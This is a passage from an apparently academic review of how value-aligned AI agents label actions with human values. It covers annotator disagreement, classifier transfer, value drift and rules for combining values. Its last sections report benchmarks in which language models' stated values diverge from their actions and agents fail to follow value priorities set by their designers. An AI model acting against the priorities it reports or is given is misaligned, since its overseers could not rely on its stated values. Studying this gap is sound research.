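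Homayounirad and colleagues trained programs to find such cases by predicting from an argument's text whether four annotators would disagree about a value. The best program had an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guesses. Careless clicks would not depend on the text, so they cannot explain all the disagreements. But a confusing text can cause mistakes as well as reasonable differences. Falk and Lapesa (2025) found in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* that a text's complexity and polarity contributed to variation in people's labels for moral foundations and values.

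Some disagreement over moral labels comes from consistent differences between annotators. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) found that a program predicted moral labels better when it modelled each annotator separately. F1 improved by about 20% for authority and purity, where people agreed less, but by only 7% for fairness. Knowing who labelled a text wouldn't help to predict random slips, so this result shows that the differences are systematic. It doesn't show that every label is reasonable, because someone who has misunderstood the definition of purity will also label texts consistently.

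The ValueEval data offer less support for the idea that each annotator interprets values consistently. Homayounirad and colleagues also tried to predict each annotator's labels and infer disagreements from those predictions, but the best F1 was 0.36, worse than guessing. They suggest that labels alone may not capture individual preferences, and acknowledge that annotation noise can look like a difference of opinion.

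The results for different languages suggest that procedure matters too. Kiesel and colleagues report that a separate leader trained the annotators for each language in the 2024 data. Differences in training or in the texts seem a more plausible explanation for the gap between 0.37 and 0.70 than German experts differing so much more than Greek experts in how they understand values. Expertise doesn't remove disagreement either, since the English-speaking experts agreed no better than the crowdworkers of 2023, although the two groups labelled different kinds of text.

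A designer could learn more by asking the same people to label the same action again a month later. Someone who reverses her own answer was probably unsure or careless. If two people still disagree after reading each other's reasons, they probably understand the values differently.

If disagreement is mostly error, a single correct label makes sense, and more annotators will help to find it. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 90% of the time. If people understand the value differently, adding annotators only shows which understanding is more common. Designers should then record how many people chose each label, or keep a separate set of labels for each understanding, as they might when the people supplying comparisons mean different things by fairness. An agent acting for Bob could use Bob's labels, and it would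 be unfair to mark a language model wrong for agreeing with him.

People who label actions can also disagree about the facts. The ValueEval annotators judged only what a text expressed about values, but the two car buyers disagree about how much damage the clean car's battery does, even though they may understand the protection of nature in the same way. Designers who collect labels for actions should therefore ask people what they expect an action to do before asking which values that result would serve or harm.

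## Whether the labels hold in new contexts and under other value theories

De la Cruz and colleagues want labels to be flexible as well as replicable, and flexibility covers four demands. An agent may meet an action that nobody has labelled, work in a new context, switch to another theory of value, or have to keep up when people change their minds about what a value means. Each demand creates different work for different people:

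| Method | New action | New context | Another value theory | Change in a value's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed table | Designers add a row | Designers recheck every row | Designers fill in a column for each new value | Designers find and correct the affected cells |
| Formula for predicted outcomes | Nothing changes if the agent can predict the outcome | Engineers adapt the predictive model, and the people affected may choose another measure | Designers write a formula for each new value | The people affected agree on another formula |
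| Labels learned from people | Nothing changes if the action resembles those that people compared | People make comparisons in the new context | People make comparisons for each new value | People compare again, and engineers retrain the program |
| Classifier trained on labelled texts | Someone describes the action | Annotators label texts from the new context | Annotators label texts under the new theory | Annotators relabel the old texts |
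| Language model with written specifications | Someone describes the action | Experts may have to add examples | A model drafts specifications from the theory's texts, and experts check them | Experts edit the specifications |

A method can work easily in new contexts but fail under another value theory. The Gini formula can label any gift in any group, but it can't label any action for loyalty. A new theory also requires new weights, whichever method is used, because someone who has ranked Schwartz's nineteen values hasn't said how much she cares about sanctity.

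### Value lists for a pandemic and for energy policy

General values such as Schwartz's apply in every context, but they don't settle how to label an action in a particular one. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a polluting factory that brings jobs to its region. Its defenders and critics can both appeal to the good of the community.

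One response is to draw up a separate list of values for each context. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this called Axies and compared the resulting lists with Schwartz's ten values. They used comments from two Dutch public consultations in spring 2020, one on relaxing COVID-19 measures (59,461 comments) and one on sustainable energy in a single municipality (3,221 comments). One commenter who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again wrote that loneliness was a bigger killer than the virus.

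Six researchers working on topics related to values served as annotators, in two groups of three. Nobody could read every comment, so a program selected which ones to show. It always picked the comment least similar to those the annotator had already seen and to the values they had written down. Each annotator worked alone for about 70 minutes, stopping when new comments no longer changed the list. Each group then spent almost two hours merging its three lists, starting with the most similar pairs of values.

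Both groups did this for both subjects. Their pandemic lists included mental health, economic security and autonomy, and their energy lists included landscape preservation, energy independence and technical reliability.

Two policy experts then rated every value from 1 to 5. They judged whether knowing citizens' preferences about it would help a policymaker, first for the pandemic and then for energy. These experts were graduate students with a background in technology and policy, and they didn't know which list a value came from. Liscio and colleagues report the differences as Cliff's delta. To calculate it, we take one value from each of two lists at random, and subtract the chance that the second has the higher rating from the chance that the first does:

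| Comparison | Pandemic policy | Energy policy |
|---|---|---|
| List made for this subject against Schwartz's list | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| List made for this subject against the list made for the other | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| List made for the other subject against Schwartz's list | −0.47 | 0.07 |

The differences in the last row were not statistically significant. The tailored lists were therefore much more useful than Schwartz's for the subject they were made for, but had no advantage outside it. Schwartz's values got higher ratings for the pandemic than for energy, probably because the pandemic affected most parts of life.

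Finally, 72 crowd workers rated how clear the values were and used them to label 100 comments on each subject. They found Schwartz's values clearer than the energy values and about as clear as the pandemic ones. But they applied the values tailored to each subject more often and agreed more about where those values applied. Agreement was low for every list, so people can apparently understand a value's definition without being able to tell when it applies. Only two of Schwartz's values reached even the level of agreement statisticians call fair.

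The two groups produced different lists. Liscio and colleagues call them consistent because every value in one list overlapped with at least one value in the other, but a single shared comment counted as overlap. One group had a value called fairness, which the other divided mainly into equal opportunities and regional benefits. The division could matter to an agent judging a wind farm that shares its profits with the village but sells shares only to homeowners. The wind farm promotes regional benefits and demotes equal opportunities, and an agent that uses the single value of fairness has to combine the two effects.

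The experiment is limited evidence about labelling. It had only two raters, and both had done the same task for an earlier version of the study. The crowd workers labelled what citizens had written, and nobody judged whether a policy would promote or demote a value. The main result is still plausible for actions. A turbine promotes universalism–nature by replacing coal and demotes it by spoiling a landscape, so a single label for that value hides the conflict residents are arguing about.

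Making a tailored list of values takes about nine hours of people's time and requires a collection of opinions to start from. A city has time for that, but an agent that enters a new context in the middle of a task cannot wait for a new list. Designers could restrict the agent to contexts that already have a list, or give it general values to fall back on.

### Classifiers outside their training data

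Even when the list of values stays the same, a classifier may not recognise them in another kind of text. Most tests of this use Moral Foundations Theory, because researchers have labelled texts from many sources with its values. Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, trained classifiers on posts from Twitter or from Reddit and tested each on both. These are the F1 scores for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT:

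| Label | Reddit, trained on Reddit | Reddit, trained on Twitter | Twitter, trained on Twitter | Twitter, trained on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Loyalty | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Authority | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Non-moral | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| All labels (micro F1) | 0.687 | 0.623 | 0.772 | 0.672 |

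On Reddit comments, the classifier trained on Twitter was almost useless for the four values. It found only 4% of the comments that annotators had labelled as care, although it was right about 79% of the comments it did label that way. This failure barely showed in its overall score, which was only 0.064 lower than that of the classifier trained on Reddit, because most comments have no moral content and it still recognised those.

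The loss may be partly due to the same label meaning different things in the two datasets. The Twitter annotators labeled care separately from harm, and fairness separately from cheating, but the Reddit annotators did not. Naranbat and colleagues kept only the labels that both datasets shared. The classifier trained on Twitter would therefore have learned care without examples of harm, while a Reddit annotator could have used the care label for a comment condemning cruelty.

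Newer systems lose less. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, compare several detectors using AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random text with a label than to a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaging their results over the datasets gives these figures:

| Detector | Trained on moral labels? | Tweets, Reddit comments and news | Five other datasets |
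|---|---|---|---|
| CHARM, their own system | Yes, including labels from all three sources | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Mformer | Yes, on all three sources | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| MoVa | No, uses a prompt | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-32B with a direct prompt | No | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The five other datasets contain everyday rules of thumb, short stories about moral violations, debate arguments, rules for judging chatbots, and Brazilian Instagram comments. CHARM's score falls by 0.05 and Mformer's by 0.08 on these texts. But the two prompted detectors, which were not trained on any of the datasets, did better on these five than on the three training datasets. The five are therefore probably easier, and the drops understate how much CHARM and Mformer lose on unfamiliar data. CHARM scores 0.12 higher than MoVa on the datasets CHARM was trained on, but has no lead on the other five.

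Skórski (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, found that trained classifiers beat prompted language models, which missed much of the moral content. This is compatible with Fu and Rizoiu's results, since he tested on Twitter and Reddit posts, where trained classifiers have the advantage.

A little fine-tuning can make a model worse at labelling unfamiliar texts. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on labelled texts and tested it on four unfamiliar datasets. Training on 50 or 300 examples often made it worse than the same model with only a prompt. After 30,000 examples it improved on most values, but the prompt-only model still had the best score in 12 of 20 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini is much weaker than current models, which may need such training even less.

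An agent that does one job in one setting can benefit from a trained classifier. If it moves between settings, a prompted model is a safer choice, though its designers should label a sample of descriptions from each new setting and check the model's accuracy on each value. These scores mostly measure whether a text involves a value. We know much less about how well judgements of promotion and demotion transfer.

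### Learning a theory from its founding texts

De la Cruz and colleagues describe their architecture as theory-agnostic. The detector takes its values from specifications that a model generated from a theory's papers, so the design doesn't require nineteen values or a circular arrangement of them.

They tested the pipeline only on Schwartz's theory, which they chose because it is well established and has a suitable labelled dataset. They say the results confirm that the pipeline is general, but the experiments varied the language model and not the theory. They list other theories as future work.

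Even for Schwartz's theory, the test can't show that the detector learned the values from the papers. The theory appears many times in language models' training data, so a model could label texts from memory. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that this prior exposure matters. Adding definitions to their prompt brought no significant improvement for Moral Foundations Theory, but for Morality as Cooperation, a less familiar theory with seven values such as reciprocity and deference, the prompt with definitions had the best score on four of the seven. Chen and colleagues suggest that these values may be harder to understand, or that the model's training data contained less about them.

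Chen and colleagues also provide the best evidence that one method can work with several theories. They developed their prompt on Moral Foundations Theory and then applied it to three others. On American arguments labelled with Schwartz's values, the prompt achieved a macro F1 of 0.44, better than a BERT model trained on such arguments. When they used it with another model, DeepSeek-V3, to classify whether social scenarios supported, opposed or had nothing to do with a value, 64% of the classifications were correct. But the researchers supplied the values, so these results don't show that a model can extract them from academic papers.

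A theory may include relations between values as well as definitions. *Beyond Independent Labels* tested whether a language model could use Schwartz's circle. It gave a 72-billion-parameter model the nineteen definitions, either alone or with a description of how the values support and oppose one another. The description changed the model's labels, but the model still did worse than a trained classifier.

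The same researchers had more success with a program that adjusts the classifier's output, slightly favouring sets of labels that contain neighbouring values and disfavouring sets that contain opposite ones. The resulting labels fitted Schwartz's circle of values better without lowering F1, and a randomly shuffled circle did not have this effect. Designers would have to remove this program to use Moral Foundations Theory, which doesn't arrange its values in a circle. Even under Schwartz's theory, the program could mislead an agent, since one action can affect opposite values.

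Some theories require a different kind of label. Common Morality, another theory Chen and colleagues used, consists of ten rules such as "do not deceive" and "do your duty". In one of their cases, a man who promised his grandfather to look after his dog discovers that he is allergic to it and finds it a new home. The annotators said that this violates the rule about duty, while GPT-4o-mini said it does not. Either way, the label records only whether the action breaks a rule, so an agent that adds up pluses and minuses would need another way to count an action that merely complies.

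A fair test of theory independence would use several theories, keep the instructions unchanged and compare the detector's labels with those of people trained in each theory. The texts should describe actions, and the labels should record which values each action promotes or demotes. At least one theory should be obscure or invented, so that the detector can't rely on memory. Researchers could also swap two definitions in the papers on a familiar theory. If the altered papers defined "achievement" as respect for custom, a detector that had learned from them would label a traditional village festival as promoting achievement.

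Researchers could find out what reading the papers contributes by running the same model with only the names of the values, with definitions written by experts, and with specifications written by another model. They should report how long experts spent correcting the specifications, because a system that needs weeks of corrections for each theory is not very flexible. They should also report how often people agree under each theory, because an F1 of 0.4 is poor if people nearly always agree but much better if they rarely do.

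### When values change

Tzeng and Dignum argue that researchers too often treat values as fixed. A system that passes every check before release can still become misaligned, because people's values change while the system stays the same. Rules become harder to maintain as values evolve, and utility functions adapt poorly to changing environments. Programs that learn from data may fail in situations the data doesn't represent.

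One of their examples is growing concern for the environment, which may require a system to put sustainability ahead of other values. That changes the weights, but the labels can stay the same. In the car buyer's case, the label on the clean car would change if people began to count mining damage as well as exhaust fumes when judging a car's effect on nature. It would also change if battery factories became cleaner, even if everyone understood and weighed nature exactly as before. A formula can account for cleaner factories as soon as the agent's predictions do, but if it leaves out mining, people have to change it.

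Tzeng and Dignum also want systems to reason about values over longer periods. Someone who usually cycles might drive to work in a storm and make up for it by giving up a car trip at the weekend. An agent that labels each journey separately will mark the drive as demoting nature and miss the plan. Labelling the whole week as one action would solve this, but the agent would then have to predict whether the person will give up the weekend trip.

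A system must also detect when its labels no longer fit. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) discuss the related problem of how an organisation can tell that its norms no longer match its members' values. For example, a vaccination requirement may stay in force after a pandemic ends. They suggest watching for repeated violations, open challenges to a norm, falling trust and emotional reactions to enforcement. A single violation may be noise, and obedience is weak evidence that a norm fits, because people may obey only to avoid punishment.

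Their paper is a research agenda, and they have not built or tested such a monitor. Designers could apply the idea to labels by recording how often people override an agent's choices. But a rise in overrides doesn't show what has gone wrong. If residents keep reversing a heating system's decision to lower the temperature, they may care more about comfort than before, no longer believe that the decision saves much energy, or have changed their minds about what protecting nature requires.

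Designers could separate these explanations by asking people the same three questions every year: what each of two actions is likely to do, which one serves a given value better, and which one they would choose. If only the choices change, the weights need review. If people expect the same results but change their minds about which action serves the value better, the value's meaning has probably shifted. Few systems could do this without help from people, and a language model can't do it from its training data alone, because that data ends at some date. A newer model may bring the labels up to date, but it may also change labels that were still right.

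### Revisions and repeatable labels

Correcting a label makes a system more accurate, but repeating an earlier calculation will then give a different result. The published specification of achievement wrongly lists status and prestige, so the detector may mark buying a watch to impress colleagues as a plus for achievement. If achievement has a weight of 0.5 and power a weight of 0.1, the purchase scores 0.5. After an expert corrects the specification, the purchase gets a plus for power instead and scores 0.1.

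The architecture of de la Cruz and colleagues updates its specifications in the background, so users may not know about an update. Two people who submit the same description, one before an update and one after, could get different labels. De la Cruz and colleagues ran the detector with another random seed, but that doesn't test for this problem.

Designers can reconcile the two demands by giving each specification a version number and storing that number with every label, along with the description and the name of the model. Replicability then means that the same version gives the same labels. The agent should compare two actions only if it has labelled both under the same version. When the version changes, an agent that inferred people's weights from their choices must estimate those weights again, because it used the old labels to interpret the choices.

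Before adopting a new version, designers can ask people to judge the labels that would change, without saying which version each label came from. Suppose a revision changes 40 labels in a test set of 1,000 descriptions, and people prefer the new label in 30 cases and the old one in 10. The revision is an improvement, but the designers should look at the 10 cases before they release it.

They also have to decide how often to revise. Ajmeri and colleagues warn that norms and values that adapt too slowly can become irrelevant or lose people's trust, while those that change too quickly make it hard for people to coordinate. The same is probably true of labels. A bank that updated its specifications after every complaint would leave its staff unable to predict which accounts the software would close, but one that never updated them would keep repeating mistakes customers had already pointed out.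 When a customer appeals, the bank needs the old specifications to explain why it closed her account and the current ones to decide whether to reopen it.

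## What labelling errors do to the agent's choice

A wrong label harms the bank's customer only if it changes what the software does with her account. Whether it does depends on the other labels, the weights, and the rule that combines them into a decision.

Suppose a company's software agent can either clean up the river beside the factory (action A) or buy out a rival (action B). The company gives universalism a weight of 0.6 and power a weight of 0.4. With invented labels, the two actions look like this:

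| Action | Label: universalism | Label: power |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean up the river | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B: buy out the rival | 0.1 | 0.7 |

### Ranking the values or adding them up

An agent can choose between actions using only a ranking of values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that some research on choosing norms represents a value system this way. Suppose universalism ranks first and the agent considers power only to break a tie. It then chooses A, because A's universalism label of 0.8 is higher than the other action's 0.1, and it would still choose A if the 0.8 were misread as 0.3. But if the universalism labels were 0.51 and 0.50, an error of 0.02 could reverse the choice, however much the actions differed on power.

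A weighted sum takes both values into account. A scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.56, and B scores 0.34. If the agent misreads A's 0.8 as 0.3, A's score falls to 0.26, so the agent chooses B and buys out the rival. The definitions in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* allow other ways of combining values, but the paper uses only weighted sums to keep value systems simple and interpretable.

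In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024), the agent gives each value a general weight and gives each statement about the world a weight relative to each value. A statement passes for a value if its weight is at least the value's general weight, which acts as a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, misreading a statement's weight of 0.95 as 0.65 has no effect, but misreading 0.61 as 0.59 excludes the statement.

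### The Choquet integral

A weighted sum gives a value the same weight whatever else the action promotes. The Choquet integral, which *On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making* uses, also takes account of how values interact. In their extension of a related model by Karanik and colleagues, Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez calculate the weight of a group of values, G, like this:

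W(G) = Σ w(v) + Σ c(u, v) × w(u) × w(v)

The first sum adds the separate weights, and the second adds a correction for every pair in the group. The interaction coefficient, c, depends on where the two values lie in Schwartz's circle:

| Position of the two values | Coefficient | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite higher-order groups | +0.25 | Universalism and power |
| Neighbouring higher-order groups | 0 | Universalism and self-direction |
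| The same higher-order group | −0.25 | Power and achievement |

Hedonism, face and humility each belong to two groups. Each has a coefficient of −0.25 with values in either of its groups and +0.25 with all others.

Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez reason that someone who cares about power probably also cares about achievement, so the pair should weigh less than the two values do separately. Few people care strongly about both power and universalism, so that pair should weigh more. But how often people hold two values together is a weak reason for giving an action extra credit when it serves two that rarely go together.

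When there are many values, the corrections can also make a larger group weigh less than a smaller one. Suppose an agent gave a weight of 1 to each of six values in the conservation group. Adding the sixth to the other five would change the group's total weight by 1 − 5 × 0.25, or −0.25. To prevent this, Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez require that when one of Schwartz's ten values is divided into narrower ones, such as personal and societal security, the weights of the narrower values add up to no more than 1.

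For the company, universalism and power together weigh 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 1.06. Dividing every weight by 1.06 gives 0.566 for universalism, 0.377 for power and 1 for the pair. To calculate an action's score, we sort its labels from lowest to highest, x₁ to xₙ, and set x₀ to 0:

Score = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) × weight of the group of values i to n

Action A promotes both values by at least 0.2, so that part gets the weight of the pair. The remaining 0.6 belongs to universalism alone:

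A = 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.566 = 0.54

B = 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.377 = 0.33

The agent chooses A, as it would with a weighted sum. But if a third action, lending the rival money to clean up its own factory, promoted both values by 0.55, it would score 0.55 under either rule. That is more than A's 0.54 with the Choquet integral but less than A's 0.56 with the weighted sum, so the agent's choice would depend only on the rule. McKinlay and colleagues describe combining values as itself value-laden, because different methods may benefit different values and different people.

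When an action also demotes values, Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez subtract the Choquet integral of the demoted values from that of the promoted ones. If buying out the rival promoted power by 0.7 and demoted universalism by 0.1, it would score 0.7 × 0.377 − 0.1 × 0.566, or 0.21. The extra 0.06 for opposed values does not apply here, because each integral contains only one of them. The interaction therefore has no effect when an action promotes one value and demotes its opposite, which is the most familiar conflict between opposed values.

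### Errors that change the choice and errors that don't

If the agent misreads A's universalism label as 0.3, A's score becomes 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.566, or 0.26. B still scores 0.33, so the agent buys out the rival. If it misreads the label as 0.5, A scores 0.37 and the agent still cleans up the river. The choice changes only if the agent reads the label as less than about 0.42. We can find the same limit for each of the other labels by changing one at a time:

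| Label | Correct reading | Readings that change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A's universalism | 0.8 | Below 0.42 |
| A's power | 0.2 | None between 0 and 1 |
| B's universalism | 0.1 | Above 0.44 |
| B's power | 0.7 | None between 0 and 1 |

Even if the agent labelled buying out the rival as promoting power as much as any action could, B would score only 0.44. Errors about universalism are more likely to change the agent's choice because the company gives universalism more weight.

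Labelling errors are also more likely to change the choice when the scores are close. If B scored 0.50, labelling A's universalism 0.7 instead of 0.8 would change the choice. An error of 0.19 in A's universalism label, the average size of ValuePilot's errors, would move A's score by about 0.11, half its lead over B in the original example.

A wrong sign lowers an action's score about twice as much as a missed value. If the agent fails to notice that cleaning up the river promotes universalism, A's score falls from 0.54 to 0.08. If it takes the clean-up to demote universalism by 0.8, the score falls to −0.38. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez also allow agents that carry out every action with a positive score instead of comparing actions. Such an agent would still carry out the clean-up after the first error, but not after the second.

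Errors that affect all the options equally mostly cancel out. If the agent overrates universalism by 0.1 for both actions, their scores rise by nearly the same amount. But if it never detects a value, it behaves as if that value had no weight. A customer could tell her agent that personal security matters most to her, but the instruction would have no effect if the detector always missed that value.

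### A simulated election

Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez tested their agent on a choice between two British parties, Labour and the Conservatives. The classifier read a short summary of each party's ideology and labelled the values that party promotes or demotes. Each simulated voter combined these labels with its own weights and voted for the party with the higher score.

They began with two voters. They based the left-wing voter's weights on known correlations between people's values and support for centre-left parties, and assumed the opposite correlations for the right-wing voter. The results were as expected:

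| Voter | Score for Labour | Score for the Conservatives | Lead of the chosen party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 0.0727 | 0.0265 | 0.0462 |
| Right-wing | 0.0636 | 0.0924 | 0.0288 |

They then created 200 voters, 100 from each profile, by making small random changes to the weights. In 98% of cases, the voter chose the same party as the original profile. Finally, they created 250 voters with random weights that followed the order of values around Schwartz's circle. Voters who cared most about self-transcendence tended to choose Labour, and those who cared most about self-enhancement tended to choose the Conservatives.

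The 98% shows that small changes in a voter's weights rarely change the vote, which is a reasonable test of the combining rule. It is weak evidence about the labels, which were the same for every voter. Two voters choosing between two parties can produce only four outcomes, so even poor labels could have given the expected one by luck. The test also used no real voters, and real right-wing voters' values may not be the exact opposite of left-wing voters'.

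One labelling problem did affect the votes. The classifier found demoted values only in the Conservative summary, which made voters without a strong ideology more likely to choose Labour, as Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez acknowledge. An error in a party's labels pushes the whole electorate the same way, whereas random errors in the voters' weights would push some voters towards each party. A labelling error would also push thousands of people's agents the same way if they all used the same classifier.

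A better test would use a survey of real people's values and votes, and check whether the agent predicted their votes. This would still leave some doubt, because people also vote for reasons unrelated to a party's values. Asking supporters of both parties to label the summaries would test the labels more directly.

### Ranking actions without fixed weights

A company may not know whether universalism should weigh 0.6 or 0.5. *Unweighted ranking for value-based decision making with uncertainty* (López-García, Criado and Such, 2026) argues that fixed weights bias the result and replaces them with upper and lower limits. Suppose universalism may weigh anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and power gets the rest. With a weighted sum, A scores between 0.38 and 0.62, and B between 0.28 and 0.52. A scores higher unless universalism weighs less than about 0.42.

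Such limits don't protect the agent against wrong labels. If it misreads A's universalism label as 0.3, A scores between 0.23 and 0.27. B then scores higher under every permitted weight, which makes the wrong choice look more certain than the right one did with the correct label.

López-García and colleagues therefore also allow the labels to be uncertain. Their method, called Rankzzy, represents each label as a fuzzy number, here a set of four numbers in increasing order. The outer two mark the limits of what is plausible, and the inner two mark the range that is fully plausible. For a measured quantity, the four numbers are the smallest measurement, the mean minus one standard deviation, the mean plus one standard deviation, and the largest measurement. The method has five steps:

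1. Rescale the labels for each value across the actions, reversing the scale for values such as cost, where less is better.
2. Find each action's lowest and highest scores under the permitted weights, which can themselves be fuzzy numbers.
3. Turn each of these fuzzy scores into a single number by measuring its distance from zero.
4. Combine the two numbers, giving more weight to the lower one for a cautious decision or to the higher one for an optimistic decision.
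5. Rank the actions by the result.

Users can also choose how the method averages across values. An ordinary weighted average lets a good label make up for a bad one. The most pessimistic setting scores an action by its worst label alone.

In their example, a university chooses between multiple-choice and open-answer exams on the basis of fairness and cost. In a survey of teachers, 79% call the open-answer exam fair, compared with 7% for the multiple-choice exam. Cost is the time that teachers need to prepare, set and mark the exam. The university gives fairness much more weight than cost:

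| Exam | Fairness | Hours of work | Lowest score | Highest score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 0.13, 0.24, 0.44, 0.62 | 2.5, 2.8, 3.2, 3.6 | 0.945 | 1.091 | 1.018 |
| Open-answer | 0.51, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.5 | 1.367 | 1.546 | 1.457 |

Even the open-answer exam's lowest score is above the multiple-choice exam's highest, so no permitted weight would change the ranking.

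The example also seems to contain a wrong sign. The multiple-choice exam takes more work, but its rescaled cost figures are higher, as if more work were better. Reversing the scale gives combined scores of about 0.79 for the multiple-choice exam and 1.78 for the open-answer exam, so the error doesn't change the choice. If the university had cared mainly about cost, with the limits for the two weights swapped, the error would have made it choose the multiple-choice exam, which is less fair and takes more work.

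Fuzzy numbers record how much the people or measurements disagree, so if a classifier makes the same mistake every time, the range will be narrow and wrong. In the third step, the distance from zero increases with the width of the range. An exact score of 0.5 has a distance of 1.00, but a fuzzy score of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, with the same average, has a distance of 1.10. An action can therefore move up the ranking because people disagree about it, which is hard to justify for a cautious agent.

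Rescaling changes which errors matter. With only two actions and exact labels, the higher label for each value becomes 1 and the lower one practically 0. Misreading A's universalism label as 0.3 then has no effect, because it is still higher than B's 0.1. But labels of 0.51 and 0.50 also become 1 and practically 0, so a tiny error that reverses their order has the largest possible effect.

López-García and colleagues tested the method on random numbers. It took less than 5 seconds on average with up to 23 values, and the slowest run, with 50 actions and 40 values, took about 34 seconds. Its rankings mostly agreed well with those of TOPSIS, an established method that ranks options by how close they are to an ideal and how far they are from the worst case. These results show that the method's arithmetic behaves sensibly, but not whether people would endorse its decisions, because the inputs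 were random.

### Values in text and values in action

The agents described so far score the possible actions and carry out the one that scores best. Many current agents instead let a language model plan and act by itself. Even if a designer gives such a model the right labels and weights, and the model repeats them correctly, it could still take an action that doesn't follow from them.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, looked for this gap in ten language models. The models filled in one of Schwartz's questionnaires and then chose among possible actions in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts. The values they reported correlated only weakly (0.32) with the values behind their choices. The 47 people in the study also showed the gap, with a correlation of 0.41.

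Huang and colleagues also asked four models to pick the action that best reflected a given value, and the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. Accuracy fell when the models had to act as a person who held that value, with the largest drop, 6.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. The models could label actions fairly well but were a little less consistent in acting on the labels. Both tests were multiple choice, and the models never had to carry out the actions they chose.

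*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models that do carry out actions. It has 394 simulated environments, in which an agent can look up and change records with software tools, and 4,335 tasks that each bring two values into conflict. The values come from 28 lists, including Schwartz's and Moral Foundations Theory. The instructions don't mention the conflict, so it appears only as the agent works. Each task has two example solutions, one for each value, and a scoring guide based on them. A language model uses the guide to score the whole record of what the agent did. Psychologists reviewed every environment, task and scoring guide.

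Dong and colleagues compared text with action by giving four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks. They report that the same model showed very different priorities in the two forms. They also prove that the two sets of values are identical exactly when both forms produce the same distribution of evidence, but the reason to think that the values differ is the experiment rather than this theorem.

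A comparison with Huang and colleagues' results supports the same conclusion. On the questionnaire, language models gave high priority to self-direction, universalism and benevolence, and little to security. In the tasks, the 14 models that Dong and colleagues tested conformed most to security, with an average score of 6.93 on what appears to be a ten-point scale, while benevolence was near the bottom at 5.23. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and situations, and because an agent that looks after records may have more chances to protect them than to help a friend.

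An agent's values also depended on its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its work. Dong and colleagues ran three models in four harnesses. Scores varied between harnesses by more than 1 point for 74% of the combinations of model and value, and by more than 2 points for 26%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, changing the harness moved conformity from seventh to second among Schwartz's ten values. They compare these shifts with differences of 0.33 to 1.25 between models. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the harness, because the figures for models are averages over many values, and averages vary less than single scores.

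They also told the three models to follow a new order of five moral values, chosen to differ as much as possible from each model's usual order. With the order in the prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five values ended up in the right place, compared with one for a random order. When they put the same instructions in a skill, a set of files that the harness makes available to the model, the average rose to 3.7, and GPT-5.4 followed the new order exactly. But the figure for skills uses the best of three harnesses for each model, and the prompts ran in a simpler harness, so the improvement may not be due to the files alone.

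Two other studies suggest why stated priorities may fail to control an agent. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) found that telling web agents which values to follow influenced their decisions, but the agents remained very sensitive to whatever stood out on the page. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) examined the internal states of language models in a grid game and a simulated shop. The models often contained information about which action had the higher expected success at the task, but did not reliably use it to choose. That information concerned task success rather than human values, but a model might ignore a correct label for security in the same way.

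The benchmark's results are better for labelling actions after the event. In a sample of 100 runs, the language model judge's scores correlated at 0.91 with psychologists' scores, and the judge and psychologists agreed 92% of the time on which value the agent had favoured or whether it was nearly a tie. The judge had an easier task than an agent that must label its options in advance, because it could see what had happened and had a scoring guide written for the specific conflict.

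A designer could reduce the gap between labels and behaviour by having a separate program calculate the scores and letting the model carry out only the winning action. This works well if the action is a single step, such as closing an account. In the benchmark, an agent could take up to 50 steps to finish a task, and a label on the whole plan doesn't determine which records the agent opens, whom it informs or what it deletes.
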